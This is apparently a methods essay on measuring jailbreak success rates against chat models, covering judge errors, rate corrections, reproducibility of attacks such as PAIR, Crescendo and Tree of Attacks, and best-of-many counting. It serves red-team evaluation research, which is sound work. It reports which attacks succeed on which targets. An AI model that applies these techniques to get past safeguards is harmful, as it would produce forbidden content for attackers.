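Huang and colleagues removed the easy cases differently. They applied 11 jailbreaks to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini, and discarded replies that contained a refusal phrase. They then labelled 330 of the remaining replies by their own definition of success. Most of the published percentages fit 73 successes and 257 failures, so readers can work out how many successes each judge would have reported.

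| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% | 35% |
| HarmBench, instructions for a general model | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |

Human labelers marked 22% of the replies as successful attacks. StrongREJECT is the most accurate of the older judges in the table, but a judge that rejected every reply would have been right 77.9% of the time. One method that relies on Llama Guard had exactly this accuracy (77.88%) and found no successful attacks. JailbreakRadar made the opposite mistake and accepted almost every reply.

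The figures in StrongREJECT's row don't match 330 replies. They match 314 replies, with 18 of 70 successes found, so 16 replies are probably missing. Including them would hardly change the recall. Huang and colleagues attribute the missed successes to abstract criteria that make the judge too cautious. The score chosen as the threshold for success could also be responsible, since a lower one would have found more of them.

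HarmBench's classifier had the opposite problem. Its precision was 53.5%, so nearly half of the successes it reported were wrong by these labels. Some of those replies may be incomplete answers, which HarmBench deliberately counts as successes, so the low precision may partly reflect a different definition rather than errors. The table doesn't show how many replies this affects.

Huang and colleagues propose JailMeter, a judge designed to ignore the irrelevant text that jailbreaks often produce. It divides a reply into short pieces and selects those that bear on the original question. Two further steps rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and JailMeter revises it until the combined rating stops improving. It bases its final verdict only on the selected text.

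Without the selection steps, JailMeter's final judge was right 87.9% of the time. One round of selection raised this to 90.9%, and the full method reached 97.3%. The final judge alone was seven points ahead of the best older method, so a good part of JailMeter's lead comes from instructions written for this definition. The same researchers built the dataset, chose the definition and designed the winning judge, and all the replies came from one target. In a second test, JailMeter accepted all 100 answers to harmless instructions, but a judge that accepts everything would get the same result.

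### The same classifier in different tests

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, needed a judge for a comparison of defences, so they labelled 500 replies themselves and tested four candidates. Besides accuracy, they give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

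| Judge | No defence: accuracy | No defence: kappa | With defences: accuracy | With defences: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 82.0% | 0.638 | 90.0% | 0.800 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 0.638 | 84.7% | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa, a small trained classifier | 71.4% | 0.380 | 74.7% | 0.493 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.339 | 78.7% | 0.573 |

All four judges look more accurate when the target has defences, but the difference may have little to do with the defences. Luo and Han drew 50 replies from each of ten experiments, including four they chose because most of the automatic labels looked questionable. The percentages fit 350 replies without defences and 150 with them, which would put all four questionable experiments in the group without defences. In that group, HarmBench's classifier labelled only two more of the 350 replies correctly than GPT-4 did.

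The samples also contained equal numbers of replies that the automatic judges had accepted and rejected. This gives enough of both kinds to compare the judges, but real attacks produce different proportions, and a judge's precision depends on those proportions.

Several of these audits tested HarmBench's classifier, and its accuracy varied widely.

| Test | Replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's own validation set | 90.1% |
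| Luo and Han | 150 from targets with defences | 90.0% |
| Luo and Han | 350 from targets without defences, probably including the doubtful experiments | 82.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 330 without refusal phrases, where only complete answers count | 80.3% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Replies to direct requests that StrongREJECT had already accepted, half of them harmful | 45% and 58% on two targets |

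The classifier did best on the validation set its developers had used, and worst on replies that had misled another judge. A paper that cites 90% accuracy for its judge should therefore show that the replies the judge scored resemble those used to measure that accuracy.

### Four judges on the same replies

Gao's data show how much the choice of judge can change a success rate. Three people had labelled each of the 596 replies, and the majority decided the final label. Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three small open chat models (Phi-3.5-mini and two versions of Qwen2.5) that received short instructions to decide whether the reply complied with the harmful request.

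The paper gives precision and recall but not the number of harmful replies. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified 47 of them, with a recall of 17.4%, so there must have been about 47 / 0.174 = 270. The true success rate is then about 270 / 596, or 45%.

HarmBench's classifier found 97.4% of the 270, or 263. Its precision was 83.5%, so it must have accepted 263 / 0.835 = 315 replies in all, for a measured success rate of 315 / 596, or 53%. The same calculation works for the other judges.

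| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies accepted | Measured success rate | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 315 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 216 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 50 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 18 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The attack success rate for the same 596 replies is 53%, 36%, 8% or 3%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges, but anyone who used it would conclude that the attacks mostly failed.

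The gap may be a different size in other tests. All three chat models are small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a larger model or better instructions might detect many more of the successful attacks. The study has a single author and uses one dataset, which HarmBench's developers had built to check their own classifier. Gao also found that harmless framing around a reply can change a judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same.

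### Correcting a measured success rate

Gao recommends reporting the measured rate multiplied by the judge's precision, alongside the original figure. This correction works well for HarmBench's classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it increases the error, because the measured rate of 36% was already too low and the correction lowers it to 29%. Gao notes that the method can't correct for low recall.

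Multiplying by precision removes the false successes and leaves the real ones that the judge found. The result is therefore always

measured rate × precision = recall × true rate.

The corrected rate is close to the true rate only if the judge misses very few successful attacks. Schwinn and colleagues use the same correction, and it makes some attacks look much weaker. They labelled only replies that a judge had marked as successful, so their corrected rates leave out any successes the judge missed.

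A fuller correction uses both of the judge's error rates. Solving the relation from Chouldechova and colleagues for the true rate α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the recall and FPR is the share of real failures that the judge accepts. Phi-3.5-mini accepted about 41 of the 326 harmless replies, so its FPR is 12.6%, and

α = (0.362 − 0.126) / (0.648 − 0.126) = 45%.

The formula must give the right answer here because the error rates were calculated from the same replies. To use it on a new test, the tester has to assume that neither error rate has changed.

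If that assumption holds, the formula is clearly better than multiplying by precision. Suppose HarmBench's classifier, with its FPR of 16%, scores attacks on a safer target, where only 5% of attempts succeed. The measured success rate would be about 20%. Multiplying that by the old precision of 83.5% gives 17%, more than three times the true rate, because precision falls when real successes are rare. The formula with both error rates gives 5%.

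If the assumption fails, the formula can give an impossible success rate. For example, the safer target might give refusals that are easy to recognise, so that the classifier accepts only 5% of its failures. The measured rate would then be 9.6%, and the formula with the old FPR would give a success rate of about −8%. The tester can tell from a negative result that the error rates don't apply, but a smaller change could produce a wrong number that looks believable.

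Correcting for a weak judge's errors also magnifies chance variation. A change of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points for HarmBench's classifier, but by about 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B, which labels 5.9% of successful attacks and about 0.6% of failed ones as successes. No correction can make such a judge useful for an ordinary test with a few hundred replies.

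It is safer to label some of the new replies than to borrow error rates from an old test. The tester takes one random sample from the replies that the judge accepted and another from those it rejected. If m is the measured rate, p is the share of accepted replies that are real successes, and q is the share of rejected replies that are real successes, then

α = m × p + (1 − m) × q.

For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 81%. About 95 of the 380 replies it rejected were real successes, so q is 25%. The true rate is then 0.362 × 0.81 + 0.638 × 0.25, or 45%. This method doesn't assume that the judge behaves as it did elsewhere, but it requires large enough samples and labellers who share the tester's definition of success. People often label only the accepted replies because those are more interesting to read, which in this example would leave out more than a third of the successes.

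### Frontier judges and whole conversations

Many of the judges in these audits are old or small by the standards of 2026. GPT-4 was the only general-purpose model in Luo and Han's comparison, Huang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, and Gao left closed frontier models to future work. Schwinn and colleagues excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judgment often led to account suspensions. Such suspensions make large, repeatable tests of commercial judges difficult for outside researchers.

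A frontier model may well be better than the older judges at telling a useful answer from an empty one. It would still need a definition of success, and its safety training could make it less likely to approve harmful text, as happened with GPT-4 in Crescendo. The older judges' error rates are therefore a poor substitute for checking the model a tester plans to use.

Most of the labels described here also apply to single replies. Luo and Han tested only single-turn attacks. Huang and colleagues included multi-turn attacks but judged only the last reply, which they found to be common practice. Judging only the last reply can miss a success that builds up over several turns. If the cinema's chatbot names the thief in its second reply and the hiding place in its fifth, the tester has the whole ending, but neither reply contains all of it. PyRIT's Chunked Request strategy obtains a secret in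 pieces like this.

The last reply can also be unclear without the earlier ones. "He put it in the greenhouse" reveals the ending only to someone who knows who "he" is and what he put there. A judge that reads the whole conversation can find out both, but it also has more harmless text to misread. To measure its error rates, people would have to label whole conversations too.

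## Repeating and comparing results, 2025 and 2026

Even after correcting a success rate for the judge's errors, a tester can't be sure that anyone else would get the same figure. "Reproducible" can mean at least three things. Suppose a magic shop has told its chatbot not to explain the tricks it sells. A tester runs Crescendo on 50 tricks, gets the chatbot to explain 30, and concludes that it gives away most of the secrets.

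| What another tester does | What stays the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescores the stored transcripts | Every question and reply | The verdicts |
| Reruns the same attack on the same chatbot | The models, instructions and limits | Every question, reply and verdict |
| Checks the conclusion with another attacker model or judge | The chatbot and the 50 tricks | The method as well |

Rescoring takes little work, but a judge that follows a fixed rule will repeat its mistakes and return the same 30 every time. Rerunning shows how much of the 30 was luck. The conclusion might still depend on Crescendo, its attacker model or the judge. Testing this requires changing the method and checking whether the chatbot still reveals most of its secrets.

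### PAIR on GPT-4 in five tests

Several groups have run PAIR on GPT-4. Chao and colleagues first reported a success rate of 62%, and Mehrotra and colleagues got 60% with the same 50 objectives, attacker model and judge. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that their PAIR results differ from the original ones because of randomness in the attacker model and changes to the hosted targets or judge between the experiments. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite PAIR from its paper and code, and measured 64%. The table adds two tests with other settings.

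| Test | Objectives | Attacker model | Judge | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, first version | 50 from AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 62% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | the same 50 | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 60% |
| Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | matched to the original | GPT-4 | 64% |
| Chao and colleagues, later version | 100 from JailbreakBench | Mixtral | Llama Guard | 48% |
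| Russinovich and colleagues | the same 50 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a second judge | 40% of runs; 76% of tasks at least once |

If Fang and colleagues also used 50 objectives, the top three rates differ by at most two objectives. The 48% comes from a test with different objectives, a different attacker model, a different judge and a newer version of GPT-4, so nobody can tell which change lowered the rate. With samples this small, the difference could even be due to chance. The lowest and highest rates in the table come from the same 500 runs, counted in two ways.

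Query counts have a similar problem. Mehrotra and colleagues tended to find higher average query counts for PAIR than Chao and colleagues had published. They believe this is because Chao and colleagues averaged only successful searches, while their own averages included failures.

### What changes from one run to the next

The attacker model, the target and the judge all generate text partly at random unless the tester prevents it. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's attacker model at temperature 1, for variety, and its targets at temperature 0. Russinovich and colleagues set every model to 0.5. In an adaptive attack, one chance difference leads to others, because a different first question brings a different reply, and the second question depends on both.

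Turning off sampling doesn't always remove the variation. Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 with settings that should make it always choose the most likely next word. The same prompt should then give the same reply, but occasionally it didn't. Two replies matched for most of a sentence, differed by a couple of words and then continued almost identically. The researchers suspect the cause was splitting the model across several graphics processors and using low-precision numbers. Such a small difference rarely matters in a single-turn test, but an attacker model that reads the reply might respond to it.

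A company can also change a hosted model without renaming it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the suffixes from Zou and colleagues' method worked on GPT models less often than earlier papers had reported. They suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime but had no way to check. Using a dated version of a model avoids this problem if the company keeps that version fixed. Once the company withdraws it, however, outsiders can't rerun the test and have to rely on stored replies.

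Even the definition of a forbidden reply can change. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues based a set of test requests partly on OpenAI's usage policy, which OpenAI has since revised several times. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed some of those requests, they had to look up the version of the policy that was probably in force when the set was created.

The tester's choices can matter more than any of these changes. In *MT-JailBench*, either a smaller query budget or a stricter judging rule was enough to change the attacks' ranking. Other testers can't rerun an attack from a paper that leaves out the budget, the judge's instructions or the counting rule.

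### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare red-teaming with clinical trials. If 65% of a trial's patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, doctors use those percentages to estimate how future patients would fare on each. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often do the equivalent of comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other, which nobody would do.

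In their account, a success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability α, which depends on three things:

- **s**, the success criteria, which define the replies that count as forbidden behaviour;
- **D**, the distribution of goals, meaning which objectives matter and how often each one comes up;
- **C**, the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows, which model the search runs on and what resources it has.

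α is then the probability that an attack under conditions C gets a reply that meets s, for an objective drawn at random from D. How the tester combines several attempts into one result also affects α. The tester never observes α directly. The list of objectives is a sample that stands in for D, and the judge stands in for s.

Two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures its own probability. A tester could define an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would be useless for judging safety.

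Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a new model on the test's prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. A test of toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxicity. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate can change while the model stays the same, because the rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling.

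The choice of objectives can make a result invalid before the attack begins. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use, and reported success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Many of the requests only ask whether the chatbot can help with a campaign, so a reply such as "Yes, which office are you running for?" could count as a jailbreak.

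Comparing categories is risky for a similar reason. If a magic shop's chatbot reveals 80% of card tricks and 30% of rope tricks, it may protect card tricks less well, or the tester may have chosen card tricks that were easier to extract. Few testers match the difficulty of their objectives across categories. The comparison would be sound if both lists reflected what customers ask, but it would then describe the shop's normal traffic and not a general weakness in protecting card tricks.

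### One attempt against the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the target model samples words. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

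The two percentages measure different things. For each objective, Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best. The suffix search ran for 500 steps but produced only one reply, using the final suffix. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). To make the comparison fairer, the researchers could have collected one reply for each of 392 suffixes from the search and counted a success if any reply worked.

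If objective i has a probability pᵢ of success on one attempt, then

one-attempt rate = the average of pᵢ

best-of-K rate = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ.

As in the *AutoAdv* example, extra attempts add nothing if an attack always succeeds on some objectives and never on the rest, and they add the most if it has the same chance of success on every objective. Two targets with the same one-attempt success rate can therefore have very different best-of-K rates.

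Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a real model. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the settings from the 2023 paper and at two higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests went from practically no chance to a small one. A small chance hardly affects the one-attempt average but makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

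They conclude that the earlier paper's gains came mainly from combining varied sampling with many attempts, and that particular settings did little to raise the success rate of a single attempt. The evidence is less clear for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where that rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods Chu and colleagues tested on this model reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of K attempts show that it beats sending the plain request K times.

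That is a sensible baseline, but the 83% is probably too high as a measure of harm. Some of the requests were harmless, and Chu and colleagues had found a 31% success rate on this model with one plain attempt. An automatic classifier also judged every reply, so false successes could accumulate over the 50 attempts. Chu and colleagues used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

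Papers often call a best-of-many rate "Top-1", but the term has two meanings. Suppose a tester tries three prompt templates on four tricks. Template A works on tricks 1 and 2, template B on trick 3, and template C on tricks 2 and 4. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of tricks on which at least one template works, which is 100% here. The paper on the GPTFuzzer method uses it for the success rate of the single best template, which is 50%. Counted by attempt, the rate is five out of 12, or 42%.

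### Using one judge to select and to score

In the Generation Exploitation experiment, one classifier chose the most promising of the 392 replies for each objective, and another decided whether that reply was a success. If a single judge did both jobs, an objective would count as a success whenever the judge accepted any of the 392 replies, so each reply would be another chance to record a false success. A separate final judge scores only one reply per objective.

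Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate was only modestly lower when a separate model selected the reply than when the final judge both selected and scored it. Reusing the judge therefore explained little of the high best-of-49 rate in this case.

However, the 2023 researchers had trained both classifiers in the same way, on different examples from the same source. The classifiers therefore probably made similar mistakes, and a reply that fooled the selecting model would often fool the final judge. This makes the experiment weak evidence about what would happen with a final judge unlike the selecting model. Franco's panel of models from five companies rejected most of the PAIR successes that the judge inside the search had reported on Claude Opus 4.8.

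### Rankings that depend on the judge

When a tester only wants to know which of two models is safer, the judge's errors cancel out if it makes the same errors on both models, but it may not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attempts succeed against each target, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. They don't state the judge's two error rates, but these follow from the other figures.

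| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes that the judge accepts | 76% | 90% |
| Real failures that the judge accepts | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Target B looks 14 points less safe than target A, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. The judge's false positives and false negatives nearly balance on target A, while most of its errors on target B are false positives.

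In a 2024 paper, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion scored the same jailbreak method with a rule-based judge and with a ChatGPT judge, and the ranking changed depending on the judge.

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku is safer than Sonnet according to the rule-based judge but less safe according to the ChatGPT judge. Switching from the first judge to the second hardly changes Sonnet's rate but raises Haiku's by 40 points, so the judges must disagree mainly about Haiku's replies. The percentages don't show which judge is right. People would have to label a sample of the disputed replies to find out.

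The same three researchers noted that Claude 2.1 often gave a kind of safe reply that both of their judges mistook for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Errors can also differ between attacks. Lingrui Mei and colleagues found that a persuasion-based jailbreak had a success rate of zero on every model they tested when scored by phrase matching, but as high as 43% when scored by their own judge. A fixed judge makes testing more consistent, but its errors can still differ across targets and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and, where relevant, for each attack.

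### How much chance remains

Even with a perfect judge, 50 objectives leave a wide margin of error. If an attack succeeds on 45 of them, the measured rate is 90%, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. With the Wilson method, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of objectives and z is 1.96. If testers repeated this procedure on many fresh samples of objectives, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

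The interval for PAIR's 60% on GPT-4 is 46% to 72%. That range includes the 62%, the 64% and the later 48%, so chance could easily produce the differences between these rates.

The interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. Tree of Attacks scored 90% on GPT-4 when GPT-4 judged the results and 74% when people labelled the same results, which is below the entire interval. The interval also assumes that the objectives are a random sample of what the tester cares about. Chao and colleagues selected their 50 objectives by hand to be representative, so the interval is only a rough guide to the attack's success rate on other objectives.

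Repeating an attack on the same tasks adds less precision than it seems to. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 tasks. If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error for the average success rate on GPT-4 would be about four percentage points either way. If each task either always succeeded or always failed, nine of the ten runs on each task would add no information, and the margin would be about 14 points. The real margin is somewhere in between. A tester who has the result of every run can estimate it by treating the task as the unit of analysis instead of the run.

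Publishing results for each objective also makes comparisons between attacks more precise. Suppose one attack gets 45 of 50 secrets from the magic shop's chatbot and another gets 40. If the better attack got the same 40 and five more, a difference that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 16. With the same totals, the better attack could instead have got eight secrets that the other missed and missed three that the other got, and chance would then be a much more plausible explanation.

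### Thirty attacks rewritten by AI agents

Fang and colleagues made one of the larger attempts to repeat published attacks. One AI agent read each paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked it against the plan. The researchers ran the resulting attacks with the original target, dataset and settings where they could. They used GPT-4o to judge three attacks that people had originally judged.

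The reproduced success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, because larger differences in both directions cancelled out. The typical gap was nearly six points, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than ten. Tree of Attacks' success rate on GPT-4o fell from the published 94% to 86% when reproduced. On 50 objectives, that would be four fewer successes, which could easily be chance.

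The procedure also favoured high results. When an attack came in more than ten points below its published rate, another agent checked the code for mistakes, and the researchers kept the new version if it did no worse. Attacks that came in too high got no such review. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the review cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the review, the average for all 30 attacks would still have been close to the published rates, at roughly one and a half to two points below them, but the review partly explains why the reported difference was only 0.26.

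Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks, first from the paper alone and then with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one attack with many components, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points. The code mainly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default values, output formats and rules for retrying. Adding it moved the average from 10.5 points below the published figure to 9.3 points above. Much of that excess is probably due to how the attacks were selected, because the researchers had chosen some of the five for exceeding their published rates.

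Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten targets with the same judge, GPT-4o. Tree of Attacks had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model from late 2025, while another attack, JAIL-CON, reached 94%. A tester who used only Tree of Attacks would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was very hard to jailbreak. On gpt-oss-120b, half the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded on 82% of objectives.

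The best kind of search also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that respond to the target's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for those that draw many prompts at random and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, random sampling did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for the adaptive attacks. Each attack kept the query limits from its own paper, so the averages don't isolate the value of adaptation, but they suggest that a ranking of attacks on one model may not hold on another.

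### Remedies and their costs

Testers can run an open-weight judge on their own computers, where no company can update or withdraw it. Chao and colleagues did this in the later version of their paper. Of the judges they tried, GPT-4 matched human labels most often (88%), but they chose Llama Guard because it had the fewest false positives and its weights are public. They say this makes their experiments completely reproducible, but that is an overstatement because five of their seven targets were hosted models. A fixed judge also keeps making the same mistakes, which developers and attackers can study.

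If testers publish their transcripts, other people can rescore the replies, recount the successes by another rule and read the doubtful cases. The transcripts need to include failed attempts and abandoned branches. Chouldechova and colleagues say many of these problems can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't sufficient. But publishing everything also releases working jailbreaks and harmful answers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, since their system makes published attacks easier for anyone to run. Restricting access lowers the risk, but fewer people can check the results.

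Human labels are the best check on a judge, but the number needed grows quickly with the size of the study. A study with ten targets and five attacks has 50 combinations. Labelling 100 accepted and 100 rejected replies for each would take 10,000 labels, and each estimated share would still have a margin of error of up to ten points either way. A tester with less money could label replies only for the comparison that the main conclusion depends on.

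Tree of Attacks costs less than $3 per objective, so ten runs on 50 objectives would cost less than $1,500. Narrowing the margin of error for a 90% success rate to five points would take about 140 objectives, and halving that margin would take about four times as many. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends choosing the number of runs by the precision required instead of a fixed rule such as 100 runs. It also recommends reporting how much results vary between runs separately from how precisely the test measures the average. For a red-teamer, an attack that succeeds in 50% of runs every week is different from one that succeeds in 90% one week and 10% the next, even though both average 50%.

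Using a separate final judge takes less work because it reads only one transcript for each reported success, but it can't recover successes that the search missed.

Testers can also save successful conversations as a fixed set and send the same messages to every target. This makes targets easier to compare and lets a developer check whether an update has fixed known failures. But the attack no longer adapts, so a low score may only mean that the messages didn't fit the new target's replies.

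A frozen set is also biased against the model on which the tester found the conversations, because every conversation in it has already worked on that model at least once and the search was not adapted to the other models. Using conversations found on several models, or leaving the source model out of the comparison, reduces this bias. The set will also become easier for models to resist as developers train on it. A tester who needs both comparability and a current estimate of weaknesses would therefore have to run the frozen set and a fresh adaptive search, and report the results separately.

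### When one transcript is enough

Many red-teamers would object that they are looking for failures so that a developer can fix them, not trying to measure anything. One verified transcript is enough for that purpose. If the magic shop's chatbot has explained how a trick works, the owner knows it can do so without calculating a confidence interval. Chouldechova and colleagues agree. They call such work a kind of "existence proof" and apply their conditions only when someone compares success rates as measurements.

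Kaur, of the security company APIsec, puts the argument mathematically. Suppose a tester wants to know whether any attack can make a model produce a certain output. If a procedure would report a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A failed search hardly changes the odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually pass the test too. The calculation depends on ε being small for the whole procedure. It may not be after a long search with an automated judge, so a person has to read the transcript.

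One failure is much less informative about how often a model fails. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts, about the size of AdvBench, meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Finding no harmful replies shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Finding one still shifts them that way by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, neither result is strong evidence. Finding no harmful replies shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.3, and finding one shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

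Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive attacks. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one failed attack cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. If both are 90%, the odds don't change, because the attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models. So a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test of safety. These rates are invented. Measuring q₀ would be difficult, because testers would first need models they already knew to be acceptably safe.

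A developer who only wants to fix failures also needs statistics to check that a fix worked. Suppose the conversation that exposed a failure succeeds one time in ten. If the developer changes the chatbot, replays the conversation and gets a refusal, that is weak evidence, because the unchanged chatbot would have refused 90% of the time. If replays are independent, the developer needs 29 refusals in a row before the chance that an unchanged chatbot would produce them falls below 5%.
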